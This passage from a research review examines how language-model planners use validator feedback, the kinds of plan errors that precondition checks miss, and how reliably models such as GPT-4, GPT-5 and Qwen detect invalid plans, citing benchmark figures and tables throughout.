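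Arya and colleagues contrast their results with those of Stechly and colleagues, whose tasks had no element of chance. The results may differ because PRISM's feedback includes how far a set of rules falls short. A score of 0.79 when 0.80 is needed is a good reason to make a small change and keep the rest.

The results are more mixed for the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave models up to three more attempts at each puzzle they failed, starting from the last legal position. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68% when its prompt demonstrated a search method and the feedback included both the error and the length of the shortest solution. When the prompt instead contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, its success rate fell as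 the feedback became more detailed. GPT-5-mini's best result was 18%, when it continued from the saved position without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 18% that way, and once with the most detailed feedback. There were only 50 puzzles, and because the retries started from a saved position, none of these conditions is a true fresh sample.

### When the failed attempt gets in the way

In Blocksworld, showing a model its failed plans and telling it only that they were wrong worked no better than sampling fresh plans. Experiments in programming and mathematics suggest that including a failed attempt in the prompt can make the next attempt worse.

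Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small models on 378 programming tasks with up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of them with fresh samples. It solved 68.8% when the prompt contained its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, and adding the test output left the score unchanged. With 7 billion parameters, the three scores were 82.0%, 80.2% and 81.0%, differences small enough to be chance. Models that were shown their own failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh samples, an effect Verma calls anchoring. The smaller model solved 56.6% in one attempt, so comparing against that score instead of the other retry scores would make the test output seem to add 12 points.

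A planning loop normally sends the failed attempt and the error message together. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated them on difficult theorems for the proof checker Lean, giving each model four tries per condition:

| The prompt contains | Qwen3.6-27B: solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B: solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
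| Instruction and notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| All four | 40 | 12 |

Showing the model the failed proof caused most of the drop in performance. On Qwen, adding the matching error message made up for this drop, while an error message from a different problem recovered much less. Most of the matching message's benefit came from 50 cases in which the failed proof used obsolete Lean syntax, which an error message can easily expose. On DeepSeek-Prover, the matching message didn't help. No kind of feedback clearly beat the plain instruction on either model.

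So an error message can help a model that sees its own failed attempt, even though the model might have done just as well seeing neither the message nor the attempt. Li and Li also ran longer loops, in which Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens and its prompts for a fresh attempt averaged 115. However, they had turned off Qwen's reasoning, and a model that reasons at length before answering may abandon a bad start more readily.

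Whether feedback helps more than extra attempts also varies by model. *DualityCert* (2026) tests models on repairing claims in quantum field theory, with a budget of 11 attempts. A strategy that used the verifier's feedback beat fresh samples by 14.7 points with Qwen-Plus but lost to them by 10.3 points with DeepSeek-Chat. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which covers programs with machine-checked proofs, Gemini 3 Flash kept improving with more rounds of repair, but GPT-OSS-120B did better when the same budget was used for parallel samples.

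In planning, a validator's message might work better without the failed plan. Schepanowski and Ling left the failed moves out of their 8-puzzle prompts but didn't test a version that included them. Stechly and colleagues always sent GPT-4 the failed plans along with VAL's message. If sent alone, the message would need rewording, since "the action at step 4" means nothing without the plan. But "A must be clear before you can pick it up" would still make sense and add only a few words to the prompt.

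## Plan errors that a precondition check misses

CAPE's checker has no formal goal, so it can't detect an unfinished task. For "make breakfast", one of the test tasks, the model could send the character to the kitchen, have it open and close the fridge, and end the plan there. Every action is possible, so the checker finds no error and the plan counts as executable.

VAL would reject this plan for an unmet goal if someone had written a goal such as "the toast is on the plate and the plate is on the table". Writing one requires deciding what counts as breakfast, and the resulting goal could reject a valid plan that serves cereal instead.

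### Plans that run but don't do the task

Nearly all the plans from CAPE's best version ran in VirtualHome, but only about half of the annotators' judgements were favourable. Raman and colleagues showed annotators each plan only up to the last step that could run, so some plans may have lost approval because they stopped early. That can't explain much of the gap. Fewer than 4% of the plans stopped early, while about 50% of the judgements were unfavourable, so nearly all the rejected plans must have run to the end. (The annotators rated half of the tasks, so the exact shares may differ a little.)

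Making plans more executable did little to make them more correct. CAPE with error causes but no worked examples raised executability by 26 percentage points over the open-loop planner, but raised the share of favourable judgements by only four points.

However, the annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.39, which means that two annotators picked at random gave the same verdict on roughly 70% of plans, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses. Some tasks were vague (one was simply "Entertain"), so people could reasonably differ about what counted as success. The share of favourable judgements is therefore a rough measure of correctness.

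Other cases leave little room for disagreement. For the task of emptying and refilling a dishwasher, one of CAPE's plans opens the dishwasher, walks to the sink, turns on the tap and rinses a bowl. The model then tries to turn off the tap, gets an error because the character isn't near it, and adds a step to walk there. The plan ends there, without emptying or refilling the dishwasher and with the tap apparently still running. The error message identified the missing step but not the unfinished task.

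*CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller gap after widening the range of errors that could trigger a repair. The system checks for wrong names and commands, for logical errors such as pouring into a full glass, and for physical errors such as an object out of reach. A rule-based program fixes the easier errors, and GPT-4 replans for the rest. In a test with ten cocktails, 5.7% of the original plans were executable. The rule-based repairs raised this to 34.8%, and adding replanning by GPT-4, which was told the cause of each error, raised it to 100%.

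Joublin and colleagues found that 87% of the plans that ran made the right drink, and concluded that correctness was independent of executability. They counted a plan as correct if it put one glass on the tray with every required ingredient and no others except optional ones. The failures included a Cosmopolitan without triple sec and a Bloody Mary with basil, both of which a robot can physically mix. The gap between executable and correct plans is probably smaller than in CAPE because a cocktail has a recipe.

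### Six kinds of missed error

The table gives an example of each kind for a robot that has to serve a boiled egg.

| Kind of error | Example | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete goal | The robot boils the egg and leaves it in the pot | A full statement of the goal, or a judge who knows what the user wants |
| Broken constraint | It leaves the kitchen while the stove is on | A rule that covers every state along the way |
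| Needless step | It fills the pot, empties it and fills it again | A measure of cost, or a better plan for comparison |
| Misread state | It treats an empty pot as full | A more accurate sensor |
| Failed skill | The egg slips out of the gripper | A monitor that runs during or after the action |
| Harm before the error appears | It cracks the egg, and an error comes up only when it tries to boil it | A check before the robot acts, and a list of actions it can't undo |

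Covering another row means adding a rule, a sensor or a judge, which will make mistakes of its own.

### Goals and constraints

A plan can meet every precondition and still fail because its formal goal is wrong. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planner that turns each instruction into formal conditions before planning begins. The system failed on 17 of 150 tasks. It produced no plan for one of them, and its plans for the other 16 ran without any precondition errors. The mistakes came from misinterpreting the instruction or picking out the wrong things in the scene. In one case, the formal version of the instruction left out a constraint.

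A plan can reach the correct goal and still break a rule along the way. In the three-block example, suppose that block C is wet and must never stand on B. The plan "unstack C from A, stack C on B, unstack C from B, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B" breaks this rule at step 2. But every precondition holds, and the final state is the same as after Plan 3, so a validator that checks only preconditions and the goal will accept the plan.

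*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such constraints. A fact may have to hold in every state, in at least one state, during at most one unbroken stretch, or before or after some other fact. In one problem, an agent must reach a red ball. It must also keep a green door locked throughout, visit room 1 at some point, and ensure that a purple box is in room 3 then or later. The shortest plan has four actions without the constraints and 14 with them. DeepSeek-R1's plan reached the ball but broke the rule about the box.

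The benchmark has five domains, and the reasoning models tested, including GPT-5, got worse as the number of constraints rose. On Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 produced these results, with 30 problems in each column:

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest valid plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

These scores count a valid plan as a failure if it is one step too long, so they overstate how often o3 broke a rule. Some of the decline may also come from plan length, because more constraints meant longer plans.

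Checking for broken constraints is fairly easy once somebody has written them in PDDL. Mantenoglou and colleagues use a program that converts each problem into an equivalent one without constraints. For example, a rule that the green door must stay locked can become an extra precondition on any action that would unlock it. An ordinary validator can then detect the violation, and a method like CAPE could in principle report it as a precondition error. But the benchmark starts with formal constraints and translates them into English, whereas a person instructing a robot starts with English and may not mention the constraint at all.

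### Needless, missing and misplaced steps

CAPE's plan for looking at a mirror had the character doing so by step 5, then continued for nine more steps in which the character found and looked at its face, its hair and a dress. Whether the extra steps count as errors depends on the evaluation. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a completed action with no useful purpose as an inefficiency, whereas omitting a required action, doing it too late or using the wrong object can explain a failed run.

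*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to look for such errors before the robot starts. In one example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice and never adds any tea leaves. The model first translates the task into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at some point, the tea is served". It then checks each action alongside the neighbouring ones, and keeps, moves or removes it, or inserts a missing action.

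The test used VirtualHome plans written by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of errors per plan, measured against a reference plan for the same task.

| Error | Original plans | Checked by the same Llama model | Checked by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 16.48 | 15.12 | 9.47 |
| Extra actions | 9.14 | 9.13 | 8.32 |
| Missing actions | 10.28 | 11.18 | 10.17 |

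With Claude as the checker, order errors fell by over 40%, but the number of missing actions barely changed. The drop in order errors is hard to interpret because Grigorev and colleagues compared each plan with a reference plan position by position, so removing one extra action near the start can correct the position of every later step. A plan that did the task by a different route would also score badly, so the results show that the plans became more like the reference plans but don't establish that they worked.

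The checker itself was often wrong. Its best F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.65, with a window of five actions. Smaller and larger windows scored lower.

### When the state or the skill is wrong

VirtualHome keeps an exact record of the current state, but a real robot has to build one from cameras and other sensors. If the record is wrong, the check can approve an impossible action or block a possible one. The robot planner in *UniPlan* (2026) failed in about 16% of cases. The most common cause, responsible for failures in 7.49% of all cases, was that the vision-language model (which takes both images and text) recognised the objects but got their states wrong. Misunderstood instructions caused failures in only 2.03%.

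CAPE also assumes that every skill works if its preconditions hold. *WorldFailBench* (2026) includes cases where a sensible step doesn't produce the result the plan requires. In one, a robot puts a bottle down in the right place, but the bottle tips over and rolls away. In another, the robot knocks down a stack of bowls while adding the third.

*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) reports planning and execution failures separately for a real service robot. The language model produced a successful plan for all ten tasks, but the robot completed only six. The other four failed in execution, mostly because the robot didn't recognise an object or person, and in one case because it had lost track of its position. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a better planner would not have helped the robot complete more of these tasks.

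Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, give a breakdown from a larger set of household tasks in a simulator. When a step failed, the agent couldn't find the object 41.1% of the time and was badly positioned 32.2% of the time. The three precondition errors that they list, such as trying to slice something without a knife, made up 10.2%. (The remaining 16.5% may include others.)

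One system prompts GPT-4o for missing preconditions when a step fails, and for missing steps if the task is still incomplete at the end. The full system succeeded on 36.5% of tasks. Removing either stage alone lowered the rate to 32.0%, and removing both lowered it to 26.0%. The final stage therefore caught errors that the precondition stage had missed, such as a missing step to clean a cup before using it. However, the final stage seems to have relied on the benchmark's own goal conditions to detect that the task had failed.

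*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) had already used a language model to separate execution failures from planning failures. After a failed run, it turns the robot's video and sound recordings into a written summary. GPT-4 then checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If one failed, GPT-4 looks back through the summary for the cause. In one run, the robot couldn't put a pot on the stove because it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier. If every subgoal succeeded, GPT-4 compares the final state with a written goal to find a mistake in the plan. In another run, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second, which no precondition forbids.

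On 100 simulated failures, the correction plans completed the task about 80% of the time for both kinds of failure. Without the explanation, the rates were 41.9% for execution failures and 56.1% for planning failures. The simulator supplied perfect information about objects and their states. In 30 failures with a real robot arm, where the program had to recognise objects itself, 68.8% of its explanations for execution failures were correct, compared with 88.4% in simulation. Every run in the test contained a failure, so it is unknown how often the system would have reported a failure in a successful run.

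Waiting until the end of a run, or even a step, to check for errors can waste a lot of time. If a robot drops a box on the way to a table, it should stop and pick it up straight away. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes a constraint for each step, such as "robot holds box". A vision-language model checks the camera image every 0.2 seconds and triggers a new plan if the constraint no longer holds. In a simulated task where the robot had a 4% chance of dropping its box each second, this raised the success rate to 94%, compared with 46% for Inner Monologue, which checks after each step, using the same vision-language model. Inner Monologue reached 96% when given perfect reports, but took 61 seconds on average. DoReMi with a better-trained detector also reached 96% and took 37 seconds.

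Improving that detector greatly increased the robot's success rate in a more cluttered task, collecting several kinds of food. The original detector was wrong in 35 of 138 test cases, and the robot succeeded 37% of the time. After further training on only 128 captioned images, the detector was wrong in seven cases, and the robot succeeded 91% of the time with the same language model.

Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If a detector ran five times a second and wrongly reported a problem in 1% of checks, independently each time, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 seconds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. Here, a false alarm would usually only cause some replanning, but it would be more serious if stopping halfway were dangerous.

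### Errors that come too late

Re-prompting after a failed step can't change what the robot has already done. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the state before it. All four Blocksworld actions can be reversed in one step, because picking up and putting down a block undo each other, as do stacking and unstacking. A mistake in Blocksworld can waste time but can never make the goal unreachable, so success there is not evidence that a method can cope with irreversible harm.

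Some kitchen actions can't be undone. REFLECT's correction prompt, for example, includes actions for slicing an object and cracking an egg, but none that reverses either one. After a mistaken action, a new plan can succeed only if some sequence of actions still leads from the current state to the goal. A robot that has cracked the egg it was supposed to boil can fetch another if there is one. Otherwise, no error message will help, because the message can change which plan the model chooses but not which states the robot can reach.

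*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar argument about software agents, which take some actions that can't be undone or compensated for. Once an agent has taken such an action, a better model or prompt doesn't reduce its consequences. The paper proposes redesigning the tools so that more actions can be undone, or putting off irreversible steps for as long as possible.

Checking the whole plan in advance, as SAGE does, can expose a precondition error at step 6 before the robot cracks an egg at step 2. But it can't predict that an object will slip, or detect that a cupboard recorded as full is empty.

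*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes that a robot may try a reversible action as long as none of its preconditions is known to be false, but must verify every precondition before taking an irreversible one. For example, the robot can reach for a spare part in a slot that may be empty without checking first, because an empty slot wastes only a few seconds. Removing a module from a unit that still has power would permanently damage the hardware, so the robot must first confirm that the power is off.

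This rule needs someone to label the irreversible actions correctly and sensors reliable enough to verify the preconditions. Because it checks only preconditions, it can also miss a plan that uses the wrong object. To throw away a carton of milk, a robot must be holding the carton and standing at the bin, and both conditions can be met with the wrong carton.

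## How well models find plan errors without an oracle

A validator misses some plan errors because nobody has written down the rule they break. A model that checks plans by itself can also miss errors that VAL would always catch, and published estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid Blocksworld plans. In October 2025, GPT-5 judged a set of plans from *PlanBench* with 99.59% accuracy. The difference comes partly from the models and partly from how the researchers calculated these figures.

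### Detecting, locating and correcting

Detecting an error means recognising that a plan is invalid, locating it means finding the step that fails, and correcting it means writing a plan that works. VAL detects and locates errors but does not correct them. A language model may do any one of these without the others. For example, it might write a valid plan on its second attempt without having noticed anything wrong with the first.

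*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. It followed up a finding by Jie Huang and colleagues from the same year that models reviewing their own reasoning often changed right answers to wrong ones and ended up with lower scores. Tyen and colleagues collected faulty reasoning from five kinds of task. The leading models of the time generally struggled to find the mistakes, even clear-cut ones, but did better on all five tasks once they were told where the mistake was. CAPE divides the work in the same way, since the simulator finds the error and the model only repairs it.

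Locating errors remained difficult for some time. In the 2025 paper *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, models struggled to find the faulty step in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured each ability separately for three older models on 500 school math problems. The percentages below are shares of each model's wrong answers.

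| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected after a request to check | Corrected with a location hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it recognised, presumably because a request to check a solution makes a model solve the problem again. The hints about location came from the models themselves and may often have been wrong, which could be why they lowered two of the three scores when the true locations had helped in the earlier study. (Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from five corrections to eight.)

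Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% in the column for recognised errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect". A test of a checker also needs to measure how many correct answers it rejects.

### GPT-4's false positives and false negatives

Stechly and colleagues measured both rates for GPT-4 in their four domains:

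| Domain | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

GPT-4 had a real but unreliable ability to check ordinary Blocksworld plans, and almost none in Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are changed. Its false-positive rate on Mystery Blocksworld was low because it rejected nearly every plan. It accepted only five of the 500, and two of those were invalid. Its accuracy was 79.6%, while rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. On ordinary Blocksworld, rejecting every plan would have scored 69%, and GPT-4's two error rates imply an accuracy of 82.4%. (The paper gives 71.8%, which doesn't match the error counts in the same table.)

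In the arithmetic puzzles, GPT-4 also sometimes calculated an expression's value correctly but still rejected it. Among expressions that equaled 24, it calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but marked only 79.1% as correct.

For GPT-4 on Blocksworld, one study found a false-positive rate of 18.6%, while another found 38 out of 45, or 84%. The figures differ mainly because the studies counted different plans.

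Valmeekam and colleagues tested a self-critique loop that stopped when the checker accepted a plan, or after 15 rounds. They scored the checker only on the last plan for each problem. They therefore counted every invalid plan the checker accepted, because accepting it ended the loop, but not those it rejected before the last round, because GPT-4 then wrote another plan. As a result, the sample includes all of the checker's false positives and leaves out most of the invalid plans it caught.

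The average of 3.48 rounds per problem allows a rough correction. Over 100 problems, the checker must have judged about 348 plans, and it rejected the 248 that weren't the last for their problem. If nearly all of those 248 were invalid, it accepted 38 of roughly 290 invalid plans, or about 13%, which is close to the rate Stechly and colleagues found. The higher figure still matters to anyone running such a loop, because the user receives only the last plan, but it isn't the chance that GPT-4 will accept a given invalid plan.

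### GPT-5 on short plans

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a simplified version of the *PlanBench* test for judging plans. Each model read a description of the situation, the actions, the goal and a plan, then decided whether the plan was valid. In a second condition, the model translated all this into a formal language, and a separate program decided. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision and recall the paper reports.

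| Model and method | Undecided | Accuracy on the rest | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 0% | 80.37% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0% | 99.59% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, formal translation | 34.61% | 52.06% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-5, formal translation | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.7% | 7% |

The percentages for GPT-5's direct verdicts are consistent with two mistakes in about 490 plans, one false positive and one false negative. Its reasoning effort was set to "low". Given sampling error, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 3%, which would still be far below GPT-4's. By the earlier formula for accepted plans, if a planner succeeds 40% of the time, about 99% of the plans it gets past GPT-5 would be valid, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

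GPT-4o accepted few invalid plans but rejected about a third of the valid ones, which is the opposite of the error that worried the Arizona State group. In their September 2026 survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues interpret the well-known failures of self-correction as findings about specific models, prompts and tasks, not as evidence that all models are unable to correct themselves. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 support that interpretation.

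In the formal approach, the language model writes a file for NuSMV, a program that checks whether a system of states can ever violate a stated property. Every fact, such as "A is clear", becomes a true-or-false variable. An action changes the variables only if its preconditions hold, and a counter keeps the actions in order. The goal becomes a statement in linear temporal logic, for example that A is on B at some point, which NuSMV then checks exactly.

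This method did worse than a language model's unaided judgment with both models. GPT-5's accuracy fell by nearly four points on the plans that got a verdict, and the remaining 6.87% got no verdict because of errors in the files it wrote. If undecided plans count as mistakes, the formal method was right about 89% of the time. It also took three times as long.

The weak point was the translation. NuSMV checks the file it receives correctly, but Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's file passed without fully reflecting the original plan. As they describe it, the encoding also requires the goal to hold only at some point, so a plan that puts A on B and then takes it off again would pass. The check's guarantee therefore applies to the original plan only if the translation is accurate. Gemini 3 Flash did much better in the 100-block experiment described earlier, where it wrote only the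 task file and the researchers supplied the rules.

GPT-5's 99.59% accuracy is the best evidence so far that a language model can find plan errors by itself. But the test was easy in several respects. Corrêa and colleagues point out that *PlanBench*'s Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. If the plans averaged ten steps, the same reliability per step would give about 85% accuracy on 400-step plans.

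The simplified test also dropped *PlanBench*'s requirement to explain why a plan fails. A checker that only labels plans as invalid can filter them, but it can't produce the kind of message that CAPE depends on. It is also unknown how often GPT-5 rejected a plan for the wrong reason. *PlanBench* has been public since 2022, so some of its problems may have been in GPT-5's training data.

Perhaps most importantly, the plans came from the benchmark, not from GPT-5. A model that misunderstands what an action requires is likely to write plans that violate the requirement and then approve them. Plans from another source contain fewer errors of this kind than the model's own plans would.

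### Why good planners may be poor checkers

Since then, models have produced valid plans far longer than anything in *PlanBench*. In the tests where Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the best conventional planner, some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for moving passengers by lift. Producing such plans does not establish that a model can find the mistakes in a long plan.

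Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 245 out of 360 counts the tasks it solved after VAL filtered out the invalid plans. The score doesn't measure how well the model finds errors without VAL, because it would be the same whether the model recognised all of its 115 failures or none of them. A user could do without VAL only if the model recognised them all.

A model writing a plan can also choose a route that is easy to get right, whereas a model checking a plan has to follow whatever route it takes. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This takes more steps than necessary, but there is little to keep track of because each block is clear when its turn comes. A plan given to a checker may instead move blocks back and forth between half-built towers.

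Replacing the names in a task with random strings no longer guarantees that the task is unfamiliar to a strong model, which is a further problem for testing how well models check plans. The renaming cut GPT-5's total from 205 solved tasks to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only slightly. Gemini's written reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains it often identified the familiar puzzle behind the strings, such as Sokoban from a grid on which something pushes boxes. Recognition isn't the main reason for its success, though, because in the four domains where it never identified the puzzle, it solved only seven fewer tasks after renaming.

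No published test seems to ask a current frontier model to judge whether long or renamed plans are correct. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026) scrambles the names in Blocksworld to different degrees, but it tests the older Qwen 2.5-72B and scores the plans that the model writes. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which also scores planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.06% of long tasks that require choosing among many software tools.

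### Results on ACPBench

A benchmark from IBM called ACPBench comes closer, because it breaks planning into separate questions. Some are about which actions are possible in a state, some about the state that follows an action, and some about whether a whole plan is valid. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on the multiple-choice version for six of the domains:

| Question | Ferry | Swap | Logistics | Rovers | Floortile | Goldminer |
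|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 90% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Next state | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Plan validity | 40% | 100% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 90% |

In Ferry, Logistics and Floortile, GPT-4o nearly always got single steps right but misjudged most of the plans. Checking a plan requires repeating these steps in sequence and carrying each result forward, and the model can't write any of this down when it answers directly. Two worked examples with reasoning raised the plan score in Ferry from 40% to 70% but lowered it in Goldminer from 90% to 30%. Every score is a multiple of ten, so each probably comes from ten questions, and the smaller differences mean little.

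*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer options. With few exceptions, the tested models scored below 65%, and Kokel and colleagues conclude in the abstract that models can't even identify which actions are possible in a given state. IBM later reported the same split for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, which did reasonably well on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but struggled with open-ended ones.

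A plan checker has to decide whether one named action is possible, not list every possible action. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks. On average, the models tested gave a correct list of possible actions 15.5% of the time and answered the corresponding yes/no questions correctly about 82% of the time.

Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 121 of the 130 plan-validation questions (93.1%) in the hard version, across 13 domains, when it reasoned before answering. The model has only 27 billion parameters and anyone can download it, so GPT-5's result on *PlanBench* doesn't look like a fluke. But the same model listed the possible actions correctly only 39.2% of the time.

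Huang and colleagues also had the model write a Python program to work through the states, and its score on plan validation dropped from 93.1% to 55.4%. Across all tasks, the model answered every question correctly when its program enumerated the states correctly, but that happened for only 325 of 1,040 questions. Ramani and colleagues had the same difficulty with NuSMV. In both studies, the model was better at judging a plan than at writing a formal description that a program could use to judge it. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Huang and colleagues tested only open models and name GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 among those they left out.

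### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may represent an error internally and still give the wrong verdict. Huang and colleagues looked for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They trained the probe to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid, then compared its predictions with the model's own verdicts on the same answers.

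Averaged across Qwen3.5 models of several sizes and different prompting methods, the probe was right 66% of the time and the models 50%, no better than chance. The paper reports how often only the probe was right and how often both were wrong. How often only the model was right and how often both were right can be calculated from the totals.

| | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
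| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

In about a third of cases, the model's answer contradicted usable evidence in its internal state. The gap was widest for questions about the state after an action, where the probe reached 88% accuracy. The probe was right and the model wrong in 45% of those cases. A plan checker has to work out the state after an action at every step.

This suggests that better prompts or training could help such models find more errors, as do the gains from making a model check one action at a time. The probe result isn't proof, because a probe can pick up patterns that the model itself never uses. The probe also doesn't easily remove the need for an oracle, since it learns from correctly labelled examples. A checker that is wrong a third of the time would also be of little use for plans.

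### The self-correction blind spot

Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on who wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the simplest example, the mistake is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected this claim when it came from the user, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without adding anything.

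Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply) / (success rate when the same error comes from the user).

A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases with the user's errors and 28% with its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Most of the test problems were mathematical, but the average was still 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking objects, which is closer to following a plan. Two commercial models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

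These errors were planted, and the model might never have made them itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and not corrected. When Tsui presented these as the user's mistakes, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so moving the mistakes into the user's message helped in only a small minority of cases.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The usual training sets of example conversations contain almost no replies in which the writer stops to correct a mistake, and the median example has no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors shrank the blind spot by 76%, and just adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank it by 89.3%. Adding one word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to correct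 the mistakes.

Tsui also found a direction in the internal states of two smaller models that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Shifting the internal states along this direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

A second explanation, from July 2026, is mathematical. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state passes from one word to the next by multiplying together one matrix per step. Let ρ be the size of the product's largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeated application makes a disturbance die away, and otherwise it can persist or grow. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word like "wait" overcomes it exactly when its strength κ satisfies

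κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The two claims don't fit together. When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would remove the blind spot in exactly the cases where it is supposed to exist. The proof of the second claim also derives the inequality in the opposite direction and then reverses it. The theory treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance that arises during generation, whereas Tsui inserted both as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots, but Tsui's account has much better support because changing the training data changed the behaviour.

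The blind spot probably matters less for the planning loops than its name suggests. In the studies of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in the *PlanBench* test of GPT-5, the checker received the plan in a new prompt, as material to examine. GPT-4's poor verdicts on Blocksworld therefore need another explanation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a fresh session, on the hypothesis that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, but it doesn't measure the blind spot. A model that has to notice a bad step while it is still writing the plan is more likely to be affected. Reasoning models, which write "wait" unprompted, should be less affected.

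### Tasks that have no solution

Sometimes the error is in the task. If the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C and C on A, every plan will fail, and the model should say so. VAL would reject each plan but wouldn't report that no valid plan exists. Even a model that judged every plan correctly could keep trying until it ran out of attempts.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks in their October 2026 study, two in each domain. They made most of these by changing one detail of a solvable task, such as removing the only truck in the city where a parcel had to go. The instructions let the models declare a task unsolvable, and the models did so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%).

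| | Attempts at unsolvable tasks | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a complete plan | 240 | 22 (9.2%) |
| Acting one step at a time | 120 | 10 (8.3%) |

The ability was less general than even these results suggest. Of the 22 successes in the first row, 13 came from one task, in which a robot's two grippers are neither free nor holding a ball and so can never pick anything up. The best combinations of model and method recognised four of the ten tasks. With a critic added, the step-by-step agents recognised none. In about 90% of the cases the agents missed, the run ended when the agent tried an impossible action.

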